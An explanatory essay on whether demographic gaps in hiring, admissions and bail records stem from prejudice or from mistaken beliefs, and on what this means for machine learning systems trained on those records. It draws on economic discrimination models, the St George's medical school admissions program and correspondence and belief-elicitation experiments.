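# Whether demographic bias in human decision data reflects values or errors

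## How a difference between groups gets into human decisions

Employers, banks, universities and courts keep records of whom they hired, lent to, admitted or released. Those records often contain a group gap, meaning a difference between demographic groups in how often people receive the favourable decision. The records are also used in machine learning, where a program works out a rule from past examples. A program fitted to them may repeat the gap, narrow it or reverse it. Which of these it should do seems to depend on where the gap came from, particularly on whether the decision-makers were acting on their values or making a mistake.

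Over a year, a hypothetical recruiter for sales jobs accepts 40 of every 100 applicants from group A and 25 of every 100 from group B. Her employer now wants a system that learns from her decisions. She may dislike people from group B. She may believe, correctly or incorrectly, that they sell less. Or she may pay no attention to the groups but rely on references that other people wrote unfairly. The acceptance rates are consistent with all of these explanations, but the case for copying her decisions is different for each.

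### The decision rule

The recruiter cannot observe how well an applicant will sell. She has some evidence (a test score, a CV, an interview), she knows the applicant's group, and from these she forms an expectation. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, write the decision as a comparison. She accepts when

Ê[a | s, g] ≥ u_g

where a is performance on the job, s the evidence and g the group. The left side is the performance she expects, and the hat marks it as her own belief, which can be false. The right side is the threshold she demands, and the subscript allows her to demand more of one group than of another.

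Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give a version that is easy to put numbers into. They restate a model that the economist Edmund Phelps had published in 1972, with a single test score as the evidence:

expected performance = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

Here γ is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than measurement error. The less reliable the test, the more the employer relies on the group average, from not at all when γ is 1 to entirely when γ is 0. Suppose the reliability is 0.5, both groups average 60, and the recruiter wants an expected performance of at least 60. She will accept anyone who scores 60 or more. Now suppose her record shows instead that applicants from group A are accepted at 60 and applicants from group B need 70. Quite different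 recruiters could have produced this pattern.

One of the recruiters sets a higher bar for group B. She expects a B applicant who scores 70 to perform at 65, which is the minimum she demands of that group. This is taste-based discrimination, which means treating a group worse because the decision-maker dislikes it or prefers another, even when expected performance is equal. Gary Becker proposed the basic model in 1957. In the version that Bohren and colleagues use, the recruiter benefits from an employee's performance and also gains or loses an amount that depends only on the employee's group. A distaste worth five points of performance therefore raises the threshold by five points.

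Another recruiter requires 60 from everybody, but group B really does average 50. She therefore expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 from a group B candidate who scores 70, which is just enough. Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a correct belief about their group's average or about how informative its signals are. Differences in how informative the signals are can affect decisions even when the groups have the same average. If both groups average 50, the threshold is 55, and the test has a reliability of 0.5 for group A but only 0.25 for group B, the cut-offs are again 60 for group A and 70 for group B, because a good score on a less reliable test is weaker evidence. The effect reverses if the employer lowers the threshold to 45. Group A then needs a score of 40 and group B only 30, because a bad score on a less reliable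 test is also weaker evidence.

In Kenneth Arrow's 1973 variant of statistical discrimination, employers' beliefs about a group are self-fulfilling. As *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains, if employers expect nobody in a group to have the skills, they hire nobody from it. Its members then have no reason to acquire the skills, so the employers turn out to be right. Their belief is accurate, but only because they acted on it.

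A third recruiter also believes that group B averages 50, but the true figure is 60. This is inaccurate statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a false belief about their group. Such beliefs have at least two sources. One is that people exaggerate a group's distinctive traits. For example, Florida has a larger share of old people than the rest of the United States, so someone concludes that most Floridians are old. People can also reach a false belief by reasoning well from incomplete information. An employer might know the averages for two populations but not know that only the stronger members of one tend to apply.

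Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last. An employer who misjudges a group overpays some workers relative to others and should lose ground to competitors who judge better. They found a theory of mistakes even harder to accept than a theory of tastes, since a taste at least gives the employer some satisfaction for the money it costs. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Arrow made a similar objection to Becker's theory, arguing that competition ought to weed out employers whose prejudices cost them money.

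The argument that competition drives out employers with false beliefs depends on feedback, and a recruiter who turns away most of group B seldom finds out how those applicants would have done. Bohren and colleagues point out that even an employer who learns perfectly from experience may keep a false belief, because testing it means hiring people who seem likely to do badly. Aigner and Cain conceded that the argument fails if all employers share the error. It seems a weak reason to assume that the beliefs behind a hiring record are true, and it hardly applies to bail judges, who have no competitors to drive them out.

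### Discrimination that arrives with the evidence

A recruiter can apply the same threshold to everyone, interpret everyone's evidence in the same way, and still produce a gap between groups. Indirect discrimination is a disparity between equally qualified people that arises because unfair decisions elsewhere have affected their skills or the evidence about them. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call it systemic and describe two ways it arises. In the first, the evidence is biased, as when teachers write less favourable references for pupils in group B than for equally able pupils in group A. In the second, the skills themselves differ because schools or earlier employers gave people who started out equal unequal chances to learn. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) give an example from criminal justice in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. If the police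 discriminate, equally risky defendants come to court with different criminal histories, and a judge who follows a race-neutral rule will release them at different rates.

The best-known legal case is Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required both white and Black employees to have a high school diploma for promotion or transfer. Fewer Black employees had one, partly because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had little to do with doing the jobs. The Court found the policy unlawful without requiring proof of a discriminatory motive. The ruling established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

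Whether a decision is fair to both groups depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren, Hull and Imas argue that researchers must choose a meaning and state it. They imagine economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. One compares Black and white patients with identical files and finds that the doctor slightly favours the Black patients. Another compares patients who gave a nurse the same medical history and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse records their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, who more often know their family's medical history. All three calculations are correct, but the economists differ in how far back they look for unfairness, and they can't make that choice from the data.

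### Values, errors and what fits neither label

Of the possible sources of the recruiter's gap, the higher threshold looks most like a value. It means accepting some loss of performance in order to hire fewer people from group B, and she could know every relevant fact and still accept that loss. The false belief looks like an error by her own standards, since she wants good salespeople and is turning some away. If someone showed her the true averages, she ought to welcome the correction and change her decisions.

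Outsiders have trouble telling values from errors, and the decision-maker may not separate them either, since people who dislike a group can come to believe unflattering things about it. Some formal models also combine them. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) give their decision-maker a single "taste" term that can stand for preferences, costs or misperceptions. This simplification is reasonable for predicting what a recruiter will do, but it does not help in deciding whether a system should copy her.

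Indirect discrimination can be divided in a similar way. A recruiter who takes slanted references at face value is mistaken about what her evidence means. If the schools did teach B pupils less, she may be reading the evidence correctly, and the schools are at fault.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of case in American law that can't be sorted into values or errors. In one, an employer has convincing statistics that women leave the workforce more often than men, but still may not mark women down for it. The employer holds no false belief, and the prediction might well save money. People who support the rule still think using the prediction is wrong, for instance because a woman who would have stayed for thirty years is marked down for what other women do.

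The other case is a sincere preference that the law forbids an employer to act on. An employer, his staff or his customers may simply prefer to deal with men. He may not act on any of these preferences, even if the people who hold them are well informed. Customers' preferences are awkward because an employer who deplores them might still lose business by ignoring them. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the law then requires an unprejudiced employer to give up profit for a wider social goal, and they conclude that the line between forbidding discrimination and requiring affirmative action is less clear than people often think.

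Even if a gap between groups expresses a value or rests on a true belief, that does not show that a system should reproduce it.

### Decisions and outcomes as training targets

Developers usually start with a training target, the quantity that a system learns to predict, rather than with these distinctions. For the recruiter's employer, the obvious targets are her past decisions and the later sales of the people she hired.

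A system that predicts her decisions will learn the cut-offs of 60 and 70, whether they came from dislike, a true belief or a false one. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is perhaps the most important way developers introduce discrimination by accident. The same problem arises less obviously when the system predicts a manager's rating of an employee, which is also a human judgment.

A system that predicts sales estimates only the left side of the decision rule, using actual sales rather than the employer's beliefs. The employer then sets a new threshold. If the sales data were complete and fair, neither her distaste nor her false beliefs would affect the predictions. Accurate statistical discrimination would remain, because if group B really does average 50, a system with access to group membership will detect that and use it. The same access can also help group B. If B applicants sell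 more than their unenthusiastic references suggested, only a system with data on group membership can detect the pattern and adjust for it.

The sales data are incomplete because nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have sold. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are available only for people who received the favourable decision. Suppose the recruiter dislikes group B and also learns things in interviews that never reach the database. She hires a B applicant only when the interview went extremely well. Her B hires therefore sell more than their recorded test scores would predict, and a system trained on those hires predicts the same of B applicants in general. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that, under their assumptions, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting system favours it.

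Their result depends heavily on its assumptions, as they acknowledge. It requires a taste-based discriminator, information that the decision-maker has and the database lacks, and a fairly measured outcome. It disappears if the developer fills in the missing outcomes by counting every rejected applicant as a failure, because the system then inherits the bias. A different prejudice would have the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a man who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only after a mediocre interview. A system that learns from his hires will underrate women. Outcome data can also be unfair, as when a hostile workplace lowers women's sales. Predicting outcomes is usually better than copying decisions, but a developer who does not know how the recruiter chose cannot be sure which group the remaining error favors.

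### Bias and noise

The recruiter has been perfectly consistent so far, but real people's judgments vary. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman separates bias, the average error in a set of judgments, from noise, the variability of the errors. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose some B applicants would all perform at 60, and the recruiter rates half of them 50 and half 60, depending on her mood. Her average rating is 55, so the bias is 5 points. Each rating is 5 points from that average, so the noise is also 5 points. The mean squared error is 25 + 25 = 50.

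Noise is visible only across many decisions. An organisation can measure it by giving several people the same case and seeing how much their decisions vary, even if it doesn't know the right answer.

A system fitted to the recruiter's ratings averages out the noise from her moods. It rates all of these B applicants 55, which halves the squared error, and the error that remains is all bias. That bias can produce a large gap between groups even when the recruiter's own decisions have none. Suppose she rates equally good A applicants 55 or 65, again depending on her mood, and accepts anyone she rates at 60 or above. She then accepts half of each group. The system rates the A applicants 60 and the B applicants 55, so it accepts all the A applicants and none of the B applicants. These numbers are contrived, but the same thing can happen to applicants near the cut-off whenever a system turns average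 ratings into yes-or-no decisions.

Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability", so variability that is wanted doesn't count. He has in mind an organisation that wants to speak with one voice, and he would not want film reviewers to agree. Some of the variation in the recruiter's ratings that looks like mood might be her response to things she heard in interviews and never wrote down. If the employer pooled the ratings of ten recruiters, some of the spread might come from disagreement about what makes a good colleague. Averaging the ratings treats all of this variation as uninformative, whether or not anyone has checked.

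## St George's medical school: a program fitted to its selectors

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began fitting a program to the pooled judgment of its own selectors. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Selectors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the application form alone, interviewed the rest, and offered places to roughly 70% of those they interviewed. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and a selector, thought a computer could screen the forms.

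*A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Franglen hoped to save his colleagues work and remove inconsistencies in their selection. He analysed how they made their choices, wrote a program to reproduce them, and kept modifying it until, by 1979, it reached a 90 to 95% correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* adds that both the program and the human assessors graded that year's applicants, but it reports agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, which is not quite the same measure as correlation. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

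The national application form contained no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later official inquiry's findings, applicants with non-European names could lose 15 points, and women lost 3 points on average. The deductions applied regardless of academic record.

### The complaint and the finding

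William Evans, a junior administrator, objected to the program internally in 1984. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) quotes a confidential school memo recording that Evans's line manager told him to keep the matter quiet, partly so that Collier, a lecturer known for his work on discrimination, would not hear of it. Other staff later reviewed the program and noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. He seems to have been right about where the rules came from, but that meant only that the human selectors had been marking these applicants down too.

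In December 1986 Joe Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, both senior lecturers, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission published its report in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson report its finding that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) also gives the number 60, but for non-Caucasian applicants in a single year. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *St George's Medical School*, and offered places to three people it had earlier turned down.

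The make-up of the student body gave no reason to suspect the program's bias. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and most other London schools had a smaller share than St George's. But a school's share of minority students is weak evidence of how fairly it selects without their share of the applicants, which nobody was recording. Younge gives another reason the numbers looked healthy. Of the non-Caucasian students who entered, 37% came through clearing, the late round in which universities fill empty places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Many minority students had evidently got the grades and entered by a route that bypassed the program's initial screening.

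The program itself was the strongest evidence, because investigators could read the 15-point deduction in its rules, whereas a human selector who made an equivalent deduction would have left no such record.

Monitoring by ethnic group began in 1990 and allowed researchers to study human selectors across the country. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied that year to the 28 British medical schools. After allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form rather than to some other difference between the groups. This does not show whether selectors disliked applicants with non-European names or believed something false about them.

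### What agreement with the panel measures

One can think of a selector's grade as the sum of three things:

grade = merit + deduction shared by the panel + the selector's own quirks

The selectors' individual quirks average out, like the recruiter's moods, but the deduction they share does not. Franglen judged the program by how often it agreed with the panel, so if most of the panel marked down foreign names, a program that did the same would score better than one that didn't.

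The Commission's figure gives an estimate of the size of this effect, assuming that the panel would have made the same deductions as the program. If the school had deleted those deductions from the program, up to 60 more applicants a year would have received an interview and, with a fixed number of interviews, up to 60 others would have lost theirs. Removing all of the discrimination would thus have changed at most 120 of 2,000 decisions, lowering the program's agreement with the panel by at most 6 percentage points. Someone adjusting the program for agreement would have seen the new version as slightly worse.

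Averaging also hides any disagreement among selectors about whether names should count. If a third of them took off 45 points for a foreign name and the rest took off nothing, the average deduction would be 15. Under the old system an applicant would have had a two-in-three chance of a reader who ignored the name. Under the program, every applicant with such a name loses 15 points. Nobody knows whether the St George's panel was divided in this way. (Averaging moral judgments from different cultures raises the same difficulty.)

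In considering what the selectors might have been thinking, Lowry and Macpherson describe two worries among medical employers, that women will take time off for their families and that some overseas doctors speak poor English. They call both points unpopular but valid, yet reject them as reasons for turning people away, because childcare and better language tests would deal with the problems more directly. The worry about English did not apply at St George's, since everyone who used the national form would have spoken English well. The program would have fitted the selectors' decisions equally well whether they took off points because of this mistaken worry or simply because they preferred British names, which is not a mistake of that kind.

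Amazon had a similar problem three decades later. It stopped trying to rank candidates for software jobs automatically after its system marked down graduates of all-women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's". A common explanation is that most people in computing are men. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2018) responded to this explanation with a dialogue that seems to be about Amazon until he reveals, near the end, that it describes St George's. He argues that a program should estimate each applicant's probability of acceptance, which would be affected by human bias but not by the overall proportions of each group. He also says that the people responsible for the St George's program should have seen the danger and audited its results.

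### If the program had predicted performance

Suppose Franglen had instead fitted his program to students' marks in their final exams. Rambachan and Roth analyse this choice, and the bias reversal they describe is easiest to follow with numbers.

In a hypothetical case, applicants from groups A and B submit forms that are identical apart from the name. If the school admitted all of them, both groups would average 60 in finals. The selectors also read headteachers' letters, which nobody enters in the database. After reading the letters, they correctly expect a different mark from each applicant, and these expected marks are spread evenly between 40 and 80 in each group. They admit A applicants from whom they expect at least 60 but, because they are prejudiced, admit B applicants only if they expect at least 70.

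The admitted A students will score between 60 and 80, averaging 70, and the admitted B students between 70 and 80, averaging 75. A model that has the forms and the marks but not the letters will predict 70 for an A applicant with this form and 75 for a B applicant. In general,

predicted mark = true average for that form and group + average hidden advantage of those admitted

Here the hidden advantage is the information in the letters, worth 10 marks for the admitted A students and 15 for the admitted B students. Setting a higher bar for B does not change the true average and can only increase the hidden advantage. If the selectors required 78 marks of B students, the few they admitted would average 79, and the model would favour B even more.

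The same prejudiced selectors produce the opposite result under two other training targets.

| Training target | People in the training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finals mark | Admitted students | 70 | 75 |
| Selectors' decision | All applicants | 50% admitted | 25% admitted |
| Finals mark, counting rejected applicants as zero | All applicants | 35 | 18.75 |

Only the first of these models favours B, and even it overestimates A applicants by 10 marks and B applicants by 15. Rambachan and Roth stress that as the selectors become more prejudiced, the predictions for the disfavoured group become both less accurate and more favourable. A school that ranked applicants by these predictions would put B applicants ahead of equally good A applicants, replacing one unfairness with a smaller one in the other direction.

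The result also applies to selectors who deliberately help a group. If they admitted B applicants with an expected mark of 50 or more, those students would average 65, and the model would rate B below A. If a school lowered its threshold to admit more minority students, a model trained on its students' marks could therefore disadvantage the next year's minority applicants.

Rambachan and Roth tested their reasoning on records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, where the bias is towards searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information. They then deleted some of the recorded searches to create artificial datasets with different levels of bias. As the bias increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model that predicted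 whether officers would search placed more of them there. Because the researchers built in the kind of bias that their theory assumes, the exercise shows that the effect appears with realistic data, but not that New York's actual records would produce it.

### Whether the assumptions hold at St George's

Bias reversal requires selectors to use information that the database lacks. The agreement figure suggests that the St George's panel used little of it, since a program working from the application form could reproduce most of the panel's decisions. If selectors relied only on the form, an A student and a B student admitted with identical forms would do equally well, because neither would have a hidden advantage. A model trained on fairly measured marks would then give the surname no weight. That seems more likely here than reversal, at least for the first stage. The interviewers who came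 next could see things that were not on the form, and any prejudice they had would also have affected which students had marks for the model to learn from.

The marks might not have been fair either. In January 2001 the Commission for Racial Equality was investigating the failure rates of minority students in medical exams at Sheffield University, according to Times Higher Education's *Whistleblowers* (2001). A Commission officer wrote that the rates suggested discrimination but did not prove it. If examiners do mark a group down, a program that predicts their marks will also give that group lower scores.

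Different measures of performance can favour different applicants, even when examiners are fair. *The Academic Backbone* followed 715 students at a London medical school. Non-white students did worse than white students in the school's basic science and clinical assessments, but equally well in MRCP(UK), a later professional exam for physicians. A program trained on the school's assessments could therefore have learned to mark non-white applicants down, which would have been much less likely if it had been trained on MRCP(UK) results. The comparison doesn't show which is the better measure of a doctor, partly because not every graduate takes MRCP(UK). Career progress would be a worse target than either. Lowry and Macpherson report that, among doctors who passed the psychiatrists' membership exam in 1981 and 1982, four times as many overseas as British graduates were still in registrar posts,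 a training grade, by 1984.

The result also depends on the kind of prejudice the selectors have. A false belief that every B applicant will score 10 marks lower than they really would has the same effect as a dislike worth 10 marks, since either raises the bar from 60 to 70. But selectors might instead wrongly believe that headteachers at B applicants' schools exaggerate, and so ignore their letters and require a form that points to 70 by itself. Suppose some applicants in each group have a stronger form, with which both groups would average 70, and their letters spread their expected marks evenly from 50 to 90. The selectors admit every B applicant with this form, and those students average 70. They reject the A applicants with the weakest letters, so the A students they admit average 75. A model trained on the marks rates B below A, although the groups are equal and the selectors were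 prejudiced against B. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination, including stereotyping, may lead to different conclusions from theirs.

Hiding the surname from the model would not reliably help. If other details on the form reveal the group completely, the predictions stay the same. Rambachan and Roth show that if those details reveal it only partly, the effect of the selectors' bias can go in either direction, depending on which group the borderline applicants resemble.

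An institution that cares only about its own results may not prefer the model trained on outcomes. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares a firm's profits when it screens disadvantaged applicants with a model that predicts performance and with one that predicts past decisions. The firm earns more by predicting performance if the people who made those decisions were only mildly prejudiced, but above a certain level of prejudice it earns more by predicting the decisions. Very prejudiced selectors accept only exceptional members of the group, so a model trained on those members' performance overrates the rest, and the firm's profits fall when it accepts weaker applicants. Jin's firm has no prejudice of its own and would copy other people's only because doing so is more profitable.

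### Inconsistent selectors as accidental experiments

Franglen regarded inconsistency between selectors as a defect. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that it can be useful, because without it a biased record contains no evidence about what would have happened under different decisions. A selector who usually rejects a certain kind of applicant might occasionally accept one, or a more generous colleague might get the form. The applicant's results then show what the usual decision would have missed.

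In his model, a screener chooses which of two types of candidate will take a job test. Suppose 80% of the disfavoured type would pass, and 40% of the favoured type. The screener prefers the favoured type, but her mood varies at random, so she picks the disfavoured type in a share q of cases. Candidates who took the test and passed are recorded as 1, and everyone else as 0, including those who never took it. A model trained on this record gives the disfavoured type a score of q × 0.8 and the favoured type (1 − q) × 0.4. The employer then always picks the type with the higher score.

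If the screener always picks the favoured type, q is 0 and the model copies her exactly. If q is 0.2, the disfavoured type scores 0.16 and the favoured type 0.32, so the model always picks the favoured type and the pass rate falls from 48% under the screener to 40%. If q is 0.4, the scores are 0.32 and 0.24, so the model switches to the disfavoured type and the pass rate rises from 56% to 80%. The model switches when q passes one third. If the difference in ability were larger, it would switch at a lower q, because fewer accidental choices would be needed to reveal the difference.

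The case where q is 0.2 is relevant to Lowry and Macpherson's remark, in their editorial, that the program merely reflected bias already in the system. A program can copy a panel's average bias and still leave the disfavoured group worse off, because it removes the occasional lapses that used to let some of the group's members through.

Cowgill concludes that a close fit to past decisions can be a warning sign for developers, since the decision-makers may have been too consistent for their record to contain much evidence against them. By this reasoning, St George's relied on the program because of a 90 to 95% figure that was also a reason to doubt that any program could have learned much from the panel's mistakes. After 1982 the school applied a single rule to every form, which ended even the few accidental experiments at that stage.

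Cowgill's argument requires the selectors' inconsistency to be random and unrelated to how good the applicant is. His way of scoring the record also corrects the bias only if the disfavoured group is better. If both types pass equally often, the algorithm keeps choosing the favoured type unless the screener picks the other at least half the time, in which case she wasn't biased. The women and minority applicants at St George's could have a fair complaint without being better than the other applicants. An employer could avoid this problem by comparing pass rates only among people who took the test, since in Cowgill's model chance alone decides which members of the disfavoured type take it.

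## Hiring: dislike or mistaken belief

Recruiters seldom leave a rule as clear as the one in the St George's program, and two applicants who look alike in a company's files may have looked different to the person who read their letters. To avoid these problems, economists run correspondence studies, experiments in which they send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group, such as a name. Because the researchers write the applications and assign the names at random, the groups do not differ, on average, in anything else the employer can see.

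In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent four to each employer, two stronger and two weaker. One of each pair carried a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did.

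Four résumés are too few to show much about any one employer, especially as 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore applied to the same companies repeatedly. Beginning in 2019, they sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large firms, choosing up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Within 30 days, the firms contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was 50% on the same measure, but much of the difference comes from the higher contact rates in the later study. In percentage points, Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap was 3.2.

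The firms differed a great deal. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and his co-authors identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag about one firm in a list of that length. Some firms favored men and others favored women, but these differences canceled out on average, so the firms' pooled records would show no gender gap.

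### What a callback gap leaves open

Random assignment shows that the name caused the difference in treatment, but not why employers reacted to it. Kline and colleagues write that they are measuring unequal treatment "however motivated". That is enough for many legal purposes, since American employment law generally forbids treating applicants differently by race, whatever the motive. But someone who wants to know whether the recruiters would, by their own standards, welcome a correction also needs to know why they reacted to the name.

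Social class seems unlikely to explain most of the racial gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether employers were reacting to class rather than race. Within each race and sex, names that were more common among the children of educated mothers did not get more callbacks, and if anything got fewer. However, the number of résumés per name was small.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked for a motive in the pattern of callbacks. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. Simple dislike does not predict this, because an employer loses more by turning away a better applicant. A low opinion of Black applicants' average skills does not predict it either, since good credentials should then do more to reassure the employer. The result would make sense if employers thought credentials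 were less informative for Black applicants, but many of the credentials, such as software certificates, were easy to verify. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see the name. Such an employer may never form a belief about the particular applicant.

Comparisons between firms don't settle the question either. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable firms, as Becker's theory of costly prejudice predicts. But well-run firms might be both more profitable and better informed about their applicants, so false beliefs could produce the same correlation. The racial gap was also larger in sectors where jobs involve more social interaction, which fits the theory that customers are prejudiced. But Bertrand and Mullainathan had earlier looked for a larger gap in jobs with more customer contact and found none.

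### One gap, many combinations of motives

The difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data. Suppose an employer offers $15 an hour to a worker from group A and $14 to a worker from group B with the same profile. If she offers what she expects the worker to produce, less the dollar value of any dislike, then

wage gap = believed difference in output + dislike

She may think that B workers produce a dollar less. She may think the groups are equally productive but dislike B workers by a dollar's worth, or belief and dislike may each account for 50 cents of the gap. She may even believe that B workers produce three dollars less and favor them by two. Bohren and colleagues call the set of all combinations that produce the same behavior an isodiscrimination curve, by analogy with indifference curves in economics. Here the curve is a straight line. Observing more of the employer's offers would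 identify her line more precisely, but not her position on it.

The same is true of the recruiter who accepts B applicants only if they score at least 70. That cut-off could come from dislike alone, a false belief alone, or a mixture, such as a threshold of 62.5 and a believed average of 55. Her test has a reliability of 0.5, so a dislike worth 5 points has the same effect as underrating the group's average by 10.

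Researchers often try to separate the motives by measuring how workers perform. Outcome tests do this by comparing the later results of borderline cases from different groups. This method works if employers' beliefs are accurate. Suppose the two groups in the wage example produce the same amount. A researcher who assumes that the employer knows this will attribute the whole dollar to dislike, although a false belief would explain it equally well. If B workers do produce a dollar less, the researcher will find no dislike, but the employer might wrongly think the groups are equal and pay B workers less because of dislike. Bohren and colleagues prove that, without assuming accurate beliefs, outcome data can at most rule out the explanation that the employer has accurate beliefs and no preference between the groups.

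Misreading an employer can do harm even when her offers match the real difference in output. In an example from Bohren and colleagues, an employer exaggerates group B's weaknesses but makes an allowance for B applicants when filling junior jobs, and the two cancel out. When she later considers promotions, she makes no allowance, and her false belief holds the group back.

To see how often economists had considered false beliefs, Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 102 found discrimination. Forty-nine tested whether it came from tastes or beliefs, but only seven, or 6.7%, tested whether the beliefs were false. Bohren and colleagues think false beliefs are a reasonable alternative explanation in nearly all the rest. If so, economists may often have attributed discrimination to tastes when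 it came from false beliefs.

### Asking employers what they believe

One way to tell dislike from mistaken belief is to measure beliefs directly, as Bohren and colleagues did in an online experiment. The figures here are from the 2021 draft of their paper; the journal version appeared in 2025. They recruited 589 "workers" in the United States and India, who answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 profiles listing a worker's age, gender, country and details such as a favorite film, and said how much they would pay to hire each worker.

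The employers had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers picked one profile and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was higher than the price, she paid the price and received one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. An employer who cared only about money would do best by offering exactly what she thought the worker would earn her. Since each correct answer earned one cent, wage offers can be compared directly with scores.

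After making their offers, the employers estimated each group's average score. The researchers then told them the true averages and asked them to make offers for ten more workers.

| Difference between groups | First offers (cents) | True scores | Employers' beliefs | Offers after seeing true averages (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 | +1.07 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 | +1.69 |
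| Younger minus older workers | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 | +0.13 |

The first offers favored Indians and men; the difference by age was not statistically significant. Employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans. They thought Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the offers, but Indians had actually scored slightly worse (a difference small enough to be chance). The offers favored Indians by 0.58 points less than the employers' belief would justify. Someone who had only the offers and the true scores, without the employers' estimates, would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans.

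The usual method gives an even odder result for gender, an apparent prejudice against men worth 2.27 cents. Men scored 3.32 points higher than women but received offers only 1.05 cents higher. The employers believed men were only 1.89 points better, which reduces the unexplained gap to 0.84 cents.

The 0.84 can be explained without hostility to men. Bohren and colleagues point out that some employers may want to pay people more equally than their expected performance would justify, which is a preference but hardly a dislike. Caution is another possible explanation. In all three rows, the believed difference is larger than the difference in offers, and employers who might lose money by offering too much could be adjusting their offers for only part of the difference they believe exists. That would leave an unexplained amount against whichever group they thought was better, even if they had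 no preference between groups. The method works better for averages than for individuals, since the correlations between employers' beliefs about a group and their offers to its members were only 0.10 to 0.15.

The employers may also have made up their beliefs to justify offers they had just made. The researchers promised half of them large rewards for accurate estimates, and this group's answers were nearly the same as the other half's. This makes a deliberate excuse less likely, though employers could still have convinced themselves of a convenient opinion. What people say they believe may also depend on who is asking. Opoku-Agyeman and Rackstraw (2026) had online participants rate workers' performance on a maths test, and randomly varied whether the study's lead investigator was Black or white. Participants rated Black workers as more productive when the investigator was Black. They may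 have adjusted their answers to please her, or she may have changed their minds. Either way, a single survey of recruiters' beliefs is a weak basis for deciding how much of a gap is error.

### Correcting the belief

After the employers saw the true averages, their preference for Indian workers halved. The drop was larger, from 2.02 cents to 0.37, after adjusting for workers' other characteristics and for differences between employers. But the gap between offers to men and women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, because the employers had underestimated how much better the men did. This growth is only marginally significant in the simplest comparison and clearer in the adjusted ones. Both changes brought offers closer to actual performance.

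A system trained on this record would face the same trade-off. If it were trained to predict the employers' first offers, it would learn to favor Indians, and to favor men by about a cent. If it were trained to predict the workers' scores, the preference for Indians would disappear and the advantage for men would roughly triple. Removing the employers' mistakes is therefore not the same as removing group gaps. An employer who wants to treat women fairly in this setting cannot do so by correcting beliefs alone, and would have to decide whether to act on an accurate prediction about a group. In real hiring, the law already settles much of that question. Kline and colleagues think courts would probably treat an appeal to group productivity as a pretext for illegal discrimination.

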